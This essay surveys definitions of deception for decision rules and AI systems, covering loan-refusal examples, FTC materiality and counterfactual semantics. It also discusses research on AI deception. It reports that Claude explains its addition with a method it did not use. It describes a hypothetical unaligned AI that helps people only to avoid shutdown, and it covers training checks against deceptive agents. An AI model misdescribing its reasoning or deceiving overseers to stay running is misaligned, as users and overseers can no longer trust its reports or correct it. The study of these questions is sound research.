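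If she requires a rule that approves at least somebody, the deception is clearly material, since all 127 remaining rules meet her standard and the real one does not. It is less clear whether the deception is material if she requires equal treatment of the sexes and one of the three questions asks for her sex. The real rule treats the sexes equally because it refuses everyone. Of the 127 rules consistent with the letter, seven treat them equally and 120 do not, so she still can't reach a verdict after reading the letter, just as she couldn't before.

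It seems better to call a vague statement material only if all the decisions it leaves open would get the wrong verdict, because otherwise it doesn't lead the listener to a false conclusion about whether the decision meets her standard. If one wrong verdict were enough, almost every false vague statement would be material to anyone who cares about the rule.

By the same reasoning, a vague statement is not deceptive if the real decision is among those it leaves open. "Your application did not meet our criteria" may be useless to the applicant, but it is true under every rule that would have refused her. An institution can therefore avoid deception by saying less. The applicant can still be misled if she reads more into the sentence, but that counts as deception only if the sentence implies what she reads into it.

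A bank that says nothing at all eliminates no decisions, so its silence cannot be deceptive on this account. The silence may still leave the applicant without the information she needs. A decision lacks transparency when too many possibilities remain on her list, whereas a deceptive statement removes the real decision from the list. The two problems can therefore occur separately:

| | All statements are accurate, or there are none | Some statement is inaccurate |
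|---|---|---|
| **She has enough information to check the decision** | Transparent without deception: the bank publishes its rule and describes it correctly in its letter | Transparent but with deception: the bank publishes its rule and misdescribes it in its letter |
| **She does not have enough information** | Not transparent, but without deception: the bank is silent or vague | Not transparent and with deception: the bank names a false rule, and she has no other source |

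Abramowitz and Mattei observe that a lack of transparency creates opportunities for deception. Under their definitions, if a decision is transparent to a person, every decision compatible with what she knows gets the same verdict as the real one. A materially deceptive statement about such a decision implies one with the opposite verdict, so it must contradict something she knows. Material deception can therefore go unnoticed only if the decision is not transparent to her or she fails to use her information.

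Immaterial deception can go unnoticed in a transparent decision. For example, when the bank approves a loan for the applicant who has no steady job and requires f2, the approval proves that the bank did not use f2, so she has all the information she needs. If the bank approves everyone but tells her that it lends only to people without steady jobs, nothing in her file contradicts this. She will believe the bank's false description but still correctly conclude that it did not use f2.

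This argument assumes that her information is independent of the bank's statements. If everything she knows about the rule comes from the bank, a false account of the rule may look to her like transparency. She then believes she can check the decision and has no evidence that she can't.

### Materiality in consumer law

"Material" also has an established meaning in advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, gives three elements that all deception cases share in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983). First, something that the seller says, leaves out or does must be likely to mislead consumers. Second, the Commission judges this from the perspective of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the misleading claim, omission or conduct must be material, meaning "likely to affect the consumer's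 conduct or decision" about a product or service.

Like the 2025 definition, the FTC's test therefore doesn't count an immaterial falsehood as deception, whereas Abramowitz and Mattei's 2026 definition counts it as a less important kind of deception. But the FTC doesn't require the falsehood to make something look better than it is, so its test can also cover the advertisement for indiscriminate lending that the 2025 definition leaves out.

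A larger difference is that the FTC looks at what the consumer is likely to do, while Abramowitz and Mattei look at whether she finds the decision acceptable. Suppose a woman's only standard is that the bank must approve her loan. The bank refuses everyone but tells her that she would have got the loan with a steady job. The refusal violates her standard whether or not that is true, so the falsehood is immaterial in Abramowitz and Mattei's sense. Yet she may spend months looking for a steady job to apply again, and that kind of consequence would make the falsehood material for the FTC.

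A lie can also change someone's opinion of an institution without changing what they do. Suppose a man who requires f2 takes out a loan from a bank that falsely claims to use it, but he needed the money and would have taken the loan anyway. A definition based on verdicts suits people who want to hold an institution to account, but it misses much of the practical harm that false counterfactuals can cause.

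The FTC also judges materiality by the reasonable consumer, or by a reasonable member of the group that a seller targets, such as children or the terminally ill, whereas an axiom belongs to one listener. The FTC quotes one of its earlier decisions to explain why a seller isn't responsible for every misunderstanding: a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker doesn't deceive them by selling it under that name. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that the FTC cites, is closer to Abramowitz and Mattei, since it also treats a fact as material if the speaker knows that a particular listener is likely to consider it important because of her own peculiarities.

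Like Abramowitz and Mattei, the FTC does not ask whether people's preferences are sensible. If consumers prefer one product to another, the FTC need not show that the preference is objectively justified.

None of the FTC's three elements refers to the seller's intention, but intention can serve as evidence for them. The FTC presumes that a claim was material if the seller knew or should have known it was false, and infers that an implied claim was material if evidence shows that the seller meant to make it. It also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller wanted to convey it. Abramowitz and Mattei's definitions don't use intention even as evidence, because they depend only on comparing the two decisions.

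The FTC is stricter about silence. It treats an omission as deceptive if the circumstances create a false expectation that the omission leaves uncorrected, but not merely because more information would help consumers. For example, a dealer who sells a late-model used car at close to its list price may mislead buyers by not revealing that the car has had unusually hard use, since some of them will assume that it hasn't. Abramowitz and Mattei's terms would give the same result only if the offer itself were treated as a statement that implies something about the car. A bank's silence could similarly mislead applicants if they had good reason to expect a warning whenever it stopped lending.

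The FTC also holds sellers liable for vague or ambiguous claims if reasonable consumers find more than one meaning in them and one of those meanings is false, even if only a significant minority read the claim that way. Fine print may not correct a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline. So a company that publishes its real rule but misdescribes it in a letter can't necessarily defend itself by pointing out that the customer could have discovered the truth.

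The FTC has recently proposed applying its test to something close to counterfactual deception. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, would apply the ban on deceptive practices to companies that market AI systems and steer their outputs towards undisclosed objectives. The proposal follows a presidential order about state laws on AI outputs. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) argued that such steering may conflict with explicit and implicit claims about what the systems are suitable for. In Abramowitz and Mattei's terms, a claim about a system's objectives is a claim about its rule. A user may therefore get an accurate answer to her own question and still have a false idea of how the system would have answered other questions.

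The proposal was not yet final when the news site PYMNTS covered it, after comments closed on 31 July. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that deception is hard to prove because an AI system may answer the same question in several ways, and the FTC has no way to tell deliberate steering from innocent error. Abramowitz and Mattei's definition does not need that distinction, since it only compares the rule the company describes with the rule the system follows. But if the same question can get different answers, it is hard to establish which rule the system follows, and a formal model that leaves out chance offers little help.

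## What makes a counterfactual statement about a decision true

In Abramowitz and Mattei's model, the statement "had the profile been x′, the outcome would have been y′" is true exactly when f(x′) = y′, where f is the decision rule. Anyone with the complete table for f can check the statement by looking up x′.

Statements about real decisions are harder to check because they rarely name a complete profile. "With a higher income you would have got the loan" changes one entry on the form and leaves the applicant to guess what happens to the others. A statement is counterfactually deceptive if it gets the profile and outcome right but implies a false rule. Abramowitz and Mattei acknowledge in their revised paper that identifying this kind of deception depends on the causal model one chooses, so people who choose different models may disagree about whether a statement is deceptive.

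### What else would have changed

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus five times her savings comes to at least £50,000. An applicant earns £30,000 and has savings of £2,000. Her score is 30,000 + 5 × 2,000 = 40,000, so the bank refuses her. It writes that with an income of £40,000 she would have got the loan. Whether this is true depends on what else would have been different:

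| What happens if she earns £40,000 | Savings | Score | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | £2,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Approval |
| The better-paid job requires a move, which costs her £1,000 | £1,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 | Refusal |
| The bank raises its threshold | £2,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 | Refusal |

Philosophers often evaluate such statements by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out an account associated with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, on which "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in all the closest worlds where A happens. Lewis first measured closeness by overall similarity to the actual world. A world where the applicant's employer gave her a pay rise last month seems closer than one where she changed jobs and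 moved to another city. In the closer world she still has £2,000, so the bank's statement is true.

But the context can change which worlds are relevant. The Encyclopedia gives an example from W. V. Quine about what Caesar would have done if he had been in charge during the Korean War. In a conversation about his brutality, it sounds right to say he would have used the atom bomb, but in one about his choice of weapons, it may sound better to say he would have used catapults. Similarly, if the applicant had asked the bank about a job offer in another city, the relevant worlds would be those where she took the job, and the bank's statement would be false.

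In *Structural counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) relies on explicit assumptions about causes instead of similarity. His causal models contain variables and equations for how they depend on each other and on background conditions. To evaluate "had X been x", we replace the equation for X with the constant x, keep the background conditions and the other equations the same, and calculate the result.

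In the example, the applicant's job determines her income and also affects her savings, because the better-paid job requires a move. If we replace only the equation for income, her savings stay at £2,000 and she scores 50,000. If we instead give her the better-paid job, both her income and her savings change and she scores 45,000. Other assumptions about her life would give other results. If she saved a tenth of any extra pay, for instance, setting her income to £40,000 would raise her savings to £3,000 and her score to 55,000.

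Neither theory alone determines what the bank's sentence means. The Lewis-Stalnaker account needs a measure of closeness, and Pearl's needs a set of equations and a choice of which variable to replace. The bank's own equation is not in doubt, since it is just the rule f. The uncertain equations describe the applicant's life, which she probably knows more about than the bank does.

Two people can therefore agree completely about the rule but disagree about which profile the sentence describes, because one expects her savings to stay the same and the other expects them to fall. The bank could remove this ambiguity by writing "with an income of £40,000 and the same savings".

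Without those extra words, an applicant who can earn more only by moving may think the bank would approve her with £40,000 and £1,000. She would then believe the rule is more generous than it is, while someone who expects a pay rise would not draw that false conclusion from the same letter. So although deception in the 2026 sense doesn't depend on the listener's axiom, her beliefs about causes can affect which decision she infers from an incomplete statement.

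The applicant also can't disprove the letter just by earning more. Adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. For example, a match that would have lit if struck might not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. Suppose the applicant moves, earns £40,000, applies again with £1,000 in savings, and is refused again. The letter could still be true if the bank meant that her savings would stay the same, although she has good reason to feel misled.

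The last row of the table differs from the others because the bank raises its threshold. Perhaps the bank is short of money and would have raised the threshold to 55,000 if one more applicant had reached 50,000. If it would have responded to her higher income in this way, the rule it was really using refuses an applicant with £40,000 and £2,000, and the formula with a fixed threshold is a false description of that rule. The formal model therefore only seems to exclude this case when it evaluates counterfactuals by changing x and keeping f the same. If the bank's response would also have depended on its cash or on other applications, these belong in the profile too.

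### Decisions that involve chance

The revised paper fits chance into the deterministic model by putting the random bits, or the draw, in the profile. This preserves the definitions, but it makes counterfactual statements ambiguous in another way, because they rarely specify whether the draw stays the same.

Suppose a lender uses a language model that approves application A 60% of the time and application B, which differs only in its postcode, 40% of the time. The model has just approved A, and the applicant asks whether it would also have approved B. If the draw is a number from 1 to 100, two quite different programs could produce these rates:

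| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that lead to approval of A | 1–60 | 1–60 |
| Draws that lead to approval of B | 1–40 | 61–100 |
| Chance of approval for B with the same draw, given that A got approval | 40/60, or about 67% | 0% |
| Chance of approval for B with a new draw | 40% | 40% |

To hold the draw fixed, we can follow Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals about what has already happened. First, we use the evidence to update our beliefs about the background conditions. Since the program approved A, the draw must have been between 1 and 60. We then replace A with B, and finally calculate the outcome for the draws that remain possible. Under program 1, 40 of those 60 draws lead to approval, and under program 2 none do. If we instead draw again, the evidence about the first draw is irrelevant, so the chance of approval is 40% under both programs.

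A well-known example supports holding the draw fixed. A man declines to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Most philosophers accept that he would have won if he had bet on heads, which assumes that the coin would have landed the same way. Loewenstein questions this consensus in *Morgenbesser’s Coin*. She notes a common view that a theory can make the statement true only by relying on the causal independence of the bet and the toss.

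Even if the consensus is right about the coin, it may not apply to a language model. If the computer generated its random numbers in advance, a different postcode wouldn't have changed them. But if the time taken to process the application affects which number comes next, the draw depends on the input.

Pearl discusses a similar problem in medicine, where researchers may want to know what fraction of the patients who recovered with a treatment would not have recovered without it. An experiment can't measure this fraction, since nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. But researchers can estimate the average effect by assigning the treatment at random.

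If the lender has saved the random number, it is in a better position than the researchers because it can rerun the program on B with that number. The result would then depend on which numbers lead to approval, and it's hard to see why an applicant should care about that. An outsider who never sees the draws cannot distinguish program 1 from program 2.

A claim about rates is therefore better, such as "with the other postcode, your chance of approval would have been 40% instead of 60%". This claim is true under both programs, and anyone who can submit applications repeatedly can check it. With 1,000 independent runs on each application, the margin of error for each rate would be about three percentage points.

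"With the other postcode, the lender would have refused you" is harder to assess, even with a new draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two views of such claims that are based on objective chance. Alan Hájek requires a chance of 100%, so the claim would be false even if the lender refused you 99% of the time with that postcode. Hájek accepts that most ordinary counterfactuals are false on this view. Hannes Leitgeb requires only a sufficiently high chance, but then two claims can each be true while the claim that combines them is false. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and two independent applications would each have had a 90% chance of approval. The chance that both would have been approved is only 81%, which is below the threshold.

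Another way to fit chance into the model is to treat the rate itself as the outcome. The rule assigns 60% to A and 40% to B, so it is deterministic and needs no random bits. Claims about rates are then true or false in the ordinary way. But the decision no longer includes whether the applicant got the loan, so the model can't express the standard "the bank must approve my loan".

### How a Claude model adds two numbers

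A false account of how a system computed an answer may not be deceptive under Abramowitz and Mattei's definition, because a rule in the model is only a table of inputs and outputs.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced part of the computation and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, while the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

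When asked how it got 95, however, Claude describes the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

This is good, though not conclusive, evidence that the explanation doesn't match the computation. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as a kind of helix. It proposes that the models add two numbers by manipulating these helices.

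In Abramowitz and Mattei's terms, carrying digits, combining an estimate with a last digit, and manipulating helices are the same rule if they give the same sums. Suppose the possible profiles are the 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the Claude model adds every pair correctly. Its statement that it carried the 1 then implies the right profile, outcome and rule, so the statement isn't deceptive by their definition.

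If the model gets even one pair wrong, such as 78 + 47, it follows a different rule from the school method. The same explanation of 36 + 59 would then be deceptive, because it implies that the model would also have got 78 + 47 right. This seems strange, because the explanation is equally wrong about how the model got 95 in both cases, yet whether it counts as deception depends on a sum the model wasn't asked to do.

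The problem also arises in more serious decisions. Suppose a bank's program guesses each applicant's sex from their name, stores the guess, and never uses it. Deleting that step wouldn't change the outcome of any application. If the bank claims that its program never tries to work out an applicant's sex, the claim is false, but it implies the right rule for approving loans. Someone who cares only about who gets a loan has no reason to object, but many people would object to the guess itself and would probably consider the bank's claim deceptive.

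### Whether a richer notion of a rule would help

A claim about a procedure implies counterfactuals about steps inside the system. If a program carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59, changing the carried digit to 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85. Pearl's method can represent this if the causal model includes the carried digit as a variable. Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step.

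The definition of a decision could therefore include the procedure. The most direct way is to replace the rule f with the program's code, so that programs with the same table could still count as different rules. But this goes too far, because even renaming a variable would create a new rule. If the bank published its code with one variable renamed, the publication would imply a decision other than the real one and would therefore be deceptive, though immaterial to almost everyone.

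If the rule were a program rather than a table of outcomes, it would be much harder to identify. Infinitely many programs produce each table, so even knowing the outcome for every possible profile would not identify the program. A full description of the decision would then require more than the profile, the outcome, and counterfactuals about other profiles.

A more selective definition would treat a rule as a table together with certain intermediate steps. Two programs would count as the same rule if they shared those steps and their outcomes depended on them in the same way. Somebody would have to decide which steps matter. "The program multiplies savings by five" may be a good description for a loan applicant, but the computer might multiply savings by four and then add savings once more. If the model included every operation, this harmless description would count as deceptive.

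The existing definitions can also cover procedures without changing what a rule is. Abramowitz and Mattei allow outcomes to be any sort of object, so an outcome could consist of the answer and a record of the relevant steps. Two programs that gave the same answers but produced different records would then follow different rules. But an applicant normally sees only the answer, so she would no longer know the whole outcome of her own case and might be unable to check a blackbox axiom from her file.

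It seems best to record only the steps that someone's standard refers to. For the bank, the record might show whether the program guessed the applicant's sex but leave out how it multiplied her savings. The false claim about guessing would then be deceptive, without making every simplified description of the arithmetic deceptive too. But such a record would still be difficult to check for a language model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the computations they had traced, even when the prompts were only tens of words long.

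## Definitions that add belief, intention or effect

Abramowitz and Mattei's revised definition of deception only compares the decision a statement implies with the actual decision. Most other definitions also set conditions on the speaker, the listener or both, so they classify many statements differently.

### The traditional account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) begins with the dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Many philosophers consider this too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would then count as deceiving people. On the traditional definition, to deceive people is to "intentionally cause" them "to have a false belief" that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

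People can deceive without saying anything false, or anything at all. Someone who wants to catch a thief might pack a bag so that the thief believes they are going on holiday. A true statement can also deceive if the speaker uses it to imply something false, which philosophers call paltering. The Encyclopedia's examples include Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which he meant people to take as a denial that there had ever been one.

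Lying differs from deception because it requires a statement but doesn't have to succeed. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade is there. On the traditional definitions, the prisoner lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade was. Under Abramowitz and Mattei's approach, there was also no deception, since what he said was accurate.

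Philosophers have proposed several changes to the traditional definition. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. This covers a man who convinces a woman that a dangerous bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan drop the intention requirement. They also count cases where someone merely lets another person keep a false belief or go without a true one.

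Chisholm and Feehan left out intention before Abramowitz and Mattei did, but their definition still depends on what the other person ends up believing or not knowing. Critics object that it confuses deception with keeping people ignorant. For example, not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. Abramowitz and Mattei make a similar distinction by treating ignorance as a lack of transparency.

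### Belief and intention in a causal game

Whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions is controversial. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, therefore define belief and intention by behaviour and use these definitions to formalise Carson's version of the traditional account. A structural causal game is a graph whose variables represent the environment, the agents' decisions and their payoffs. Arrows show how the variables depend on each other and what each agent observes. An agent's policy specifies how it decides given what it observes.

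In their main example, a signaller is strong with a probability of 90% and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, and it either defends its position or retreats. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and then decides whether to attack. The target gets a payoff of 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and otherwise 0. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak:

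| Signaller | Defends, no attack | Retreats, attack | Retreats, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get only 1 by retreating. The target does best by not attacking when the signaller defends, because the signaller is strong nine times out of ten.

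*Belief.* An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would act differently if it knew the proposition was false. The target doesn't attack. It would do the same if it knew the signaller was strong, but would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so it believes the signaller is strong. This belief is false when the signaller is weak.

*Intention.* An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting as it did. It has this intention if it would have decided differently had the effect been guaranteed whatever it did. A weak signaller defends in order to prevent the attack, because if the target never attacked, the signaller would retreat and get 3 instead of 2.

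A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller does not believe it. The weak signaller meets all three conditions.

The definition excludes honest mistakes. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate sincerely makes a wrong call. He causes a false belief but does not deceive, because he holds that belief himself. The definition also excludes a case in which a submarine honestly reports a minefield's position to another vessel, but the vessel receives the wrong position because of noise on the line. The submarine means to influence the other vessel's course but not to give it a false belief.

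Belief and intention are thus both defined by what someone would have decided in different circumstances. That an applicant believes a bank's letter means that she would have acted differently if she had known it was false. If the bank intended the letter to stop her from complaining, that means it would have written something else if she would not have complained whatever the letter said. An evaluator who starts by asking about the bank's lending rule therefore also needs to know how the bank chooses its letters and how applicants respond to them.

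This behavioural test of belief can give odd results. The weak signaller has observed that it is weak, but it would defend either way, so by the test it believes neither that it is weak nor that it is strong. Suppose also that a clerk reads out a script saying that his bank lends to people with steady jobs. He sincerely thinks this is true, but he would read it out even if he knew it was false, so by the test he does not believe it. If he reads it out only to make an applicant go away, and she believes it, he deceives her by this definition even though he is sincere.

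In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned these definitions into an automatic check. The check searches every possible setting of a game for one in which all the conditions hold. During training, whenever the agent found a better policy, the program adopted it only if it passed the check. The researchers compared this with a method that prevents the agent from learning to influence the target at all. The definitions also appear in a longer paper co-written by Tom Everitt.

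Without either safeguard, the agent learned to deceive in both test games. In the game about attack and retreat, both safeguards led to the best honest policy. In the other game, the target bet on which of three numbers had come up. A correct bet usually rewarded the signaller, but occasionally a particular wrong bet gave it a larger reward. Because the signaller could earn rewards only by influencing the bet, the agent that could not learn to influence the target learned nothing useful. The agent with the check learned to report honestly.

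These games have two and six possible settings, so an evaluator can easily test them all. Sahbane and colleagues note that this may be infeasible for larger problems, where the evaluator might have to test a sample. Their check also requires a safe policy to start from, because it tests intention by comparing the agent's policy with an alternative. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

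### Incentives instead of intentions

A year earlier, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, had defined an *incentive to deceive* in three steps, without referring to belief or intention. A signaller has an incentive to influence a target's decision if some policy that is worse for the signaller would have led to a different decision. It has an incentive to signal a fact if the incentive to influence would disappear once the target could observe the fact directly. It has an incentive to deceive if, in addition, the target's decision differs from the one the target would have made after observing the fact.

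In their example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned, and a human decides whether to shut it down. An unaligned system gets 1 for refusing to help people and loses 1 for helping, but it also gets 10 for staying on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. If the human shuts down only systems that don't help, the unaligned system gets 9 by helping and −9 by refusing, so it helps and stays on. The human would have shut the system down if they had known it was unaligned, so it has an incentive to deceive.

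The definition also covers cases that few people would call deception. For example, a system might be rewarded for predicting a diamond's location in coordinates so precise that its operator can't understand them. It gains nothing from the operator's confusion, but under the definition it still has an incentive to deceive him about whether the diamond is in the vault. The definition also covers a system that is rewarded for preventing nuclear launches and withholds an intelligence report without reading it, because the human is unlikely to launch without more information.

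Even the honest umpire seems to have an incentive to deceive if his payoff depends on the player ending up with the right belief. The player would act differently in the 1% of cases where the umpire is wrong, and the definition makes no exception for error. Ward and colleagues say they based the definition on truthfulness (accurate signals about the facts) instead of honesty (accurate signals about one's own beliefs). They regard the definition's breadth as both a strength and a weakness. A guarantee that a system has no such incentive would rule out many kinds of deception, but finding an incentive reveals little about which kind is involved.

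Zachary Kenton and colleagues give a narrower, functional definition, adapted from research on animal communication. It requires a receiver to respond to a signal, or to the lack of one, in a way that benefits the signaller. The response must also be one that would be appropriate if a certain claim were true, and that claim must be false. The definition fits well when an applicant accepts a false explanation and leaves quietly. It is less clear what would benefit a language model, but Kenton and colleagues suggest judging this by its training objective or by an objective inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

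### Effects on the listener

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception by whether the listener would have been better off without the speaker. They call the difference *regret*. It is the reward she could expect from acting on her earlier beliefs, minus the reward she can expect after hearing the speaker. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the text is clear about what positive regret means.)

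Suppose a bank that refuses everyone sends an applicant a letter saying that a steady job would have got her the loan. Without the letter, she would have gone to another lender, which would have been worth £300 to her. Because of the letter, she spends £100 looking for a job and gets nothing. Her regret is 300 − (−100) = £400, so the bank is deceptive.

But the regret would be the same if the bank really did lend to people with steady jobs and she couldn't find one. An accurate letter would then count as deceptive because it led to a bad result. The reward can instead be the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, which avoids this problem because the accurate letter would make her beliefs more accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues treat both choices of reward as instances of the same definition and think the reward has to be chosen carefully.

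They tested both on three situations: a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. Fifty people each rated how deceptive the speaker was in ten random exchanges per situation. The table shows how strongly these ratings correlated with the two kinds of regret, with a combination of them, and with ratings by the language model GPT-4:

| Situation | Regret in outcomes | Regret in beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4 |
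|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the effect on beliefs more closely than the effect on outcomes in all three situations. The combined score comes from a regression, so part of its advantage may be due to fitting. The correlations for nutrition and small talk are modest, and the comparison doesn't include a measure of the speaker's intention, so it can't show whether intention would have explained the ratings better.

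Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also looks at effects but compares the listener's beliefs with those she would hold if she were better informed. An AI system's statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs "further away from the beliefs that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". Conditions are semi-ideal if she has been presented with all publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think, even if she reasons badly.

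Tarsney avoids using the truth as the standard because he doesn't want AI systems to correct people's beliefs by manipulating them. Under that standard, for example, a system could conceal evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. Under his definition, concealing the evidence is deceptive if it moves people away from what they would think with all the evidence.

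The definition works less well when the facts are secret. Suppose a bank's language model tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a steady job, although the bank lends to nobody. The statement raises her confidence in this claim from 50% to 90%. If the public evidence would have led her to 60%, the gap between her confidence and that figure has grown from 10 points to 30, so the statement is deceptive. But if the bank has concealed its policy well, the public evidence might have led her to 85%. The gap has then shrunk from 35 points to 5, so the false statement does not count as deceptive. The definition can therefore miss false statements about a well-hidden rule, which is where counterfactual deception is most likely to go unnoticed.

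### Six cases under six definitions

In every case except the one about the minimum income, the bank refuses everyone, including an applicant who has no steady job. She believes what the bank tells her unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Case | Statement | Traditional | Causal game | Incentive | Regret in beliefs | Semi-ideal beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest mistake:** a clerk misreads the manual and says a steady job would have got her the loan | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
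| **Misleading truth:** "You have no steady job, and we can't offer you a loan" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| **Silence:** the bank gives no reason, and she goes on assuming that a steady job would have helped | No | Disputed | If intended | Yes | No | No |
| **Disbelieved falsehood:** the bank says a steady job would have helped, but she knows it has stopped lending | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
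| **Helpful falsehood:** she thinks the minimum income is £60,000, and a clerk who knows it is £40,000 says £45,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Usually not |
| **Explanation without knowledge:** a language model refuses her and says a steady job would have helped, without any information about how it decided | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The "Statement" column uses Abramowitz and Mattei's revised definition. The "Incentive" column assumes that the speaker's payoff depends on what the listener does next, and that the statement influences her only through what it conveys about the rule. "Usually" means the answer depends on what public information would have led her to believe.

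The misleading truth states two accurate facts and leaves her to connect them. Read literally, it is consistent with every rule under which she would have been refused, including the real one, so it is not deceptive under the statement-based definition unless the word "and" implies a reason. Under the other definitions, we don't need to settle what the sentence implies, because they depend on what she comes to believe or do.

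The definitions treat silence differently for another reason. The traditional account covers silence that causes a false belief, but philosophers disagree about whether someone deceives by merely leaving an existing false belief uncorrected. In the causal game, staying silent is a decision, so it can be deceptive if the bank chose it to prevent a complaint. The regret is zero because her beliefs are the same as before. Tarsney's definition applies only to statements, including those that mislead by leaving something out.

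The difference between accuracy and effect is clearest when a falsehood helps the listener. Suppose the applicant earns £50,000. She had not planned to apply, but after hearing the clerk's false statement she does, and she gets the loan. The traditional definition still counts this as deception, because her belief is false and the clerk knows it. In the causal game, her behaviour doesn't show that she believes the wrong figure, because she would apply whether the minimum was £40,000 or £45,000. Abdulhai and colleagues would call the clerk altruistic.

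If a system explains a decision without knowing how it decided, the causal definition classifies the explanation by why the system gave it. Suppose the explanation is false, the applicant believes it, and the system would have given it whichever rule it had used. The system then doesn't believe the explanation in the behavioural sense. The remaining condition is intention, which requires that the system would have given a different explanation if the applicant's response had been guaranteed. A model that learned to say whatever satisfies users might meet this condition, while one that only imitates typical refusal letters might not. Under the statement-based definition, the explanation is deceptive in both cases, but it wouldn't be if it happened to be right.

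### What an evaluator has to know

The definitions require quite different evidence:

| Definition | About the facts | About the speaker | About the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The real decision and the one the statement implies | Nothing | Nothing, except her axiom if materiality matters |
| Traditional | Whether her belief is false | His beliefs and intentions | What she came to believe and why |
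| Causal game | Whether her belief is false | What he would have done with other information, or if her decision had been guaranteed | What she would have done if she had known the truth |
| Incentive | The fact he might signal | His payoffs and possible policies | Her payoffs, and what she would have done after observing the fact |
| Regret | The real state of affairs | What he communicates | Her beliefs before and after, and her rewards |
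| Semi-ideal beliefs | All relevant public information | Nothing | Her beliefs before, after and under semi-ideal conditions |

Only the statement-based definition can be applied without information about the listener. But confirming a statement may require knowing the complete decision rule, although a single case can be enough to refute one.

Tarsney's definition doesn't require the evaluator to decide what is true, but it does require a lot of data about people. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of a model. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context to them. He also proposes that publishers of AI-generated text disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output. These disclosures would help show whether someone had asked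 the model to mislead people, but they would not reveal the rule behind a loan decision.

### Whether deception requires intention

The main objection to the statement-based definition is that it treats error and deception alike. Many philosophers say that a person who unintentionally causes a false belief has misled someone but not deceived them. This distinction matters for blame and can also help predict behaviour. A clerk who misread the manual will probably stop making the false claim once somebody corrects him. A bank that wants to avoid complaints may just replace one false explanation with another. Tarsney accepts that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't.

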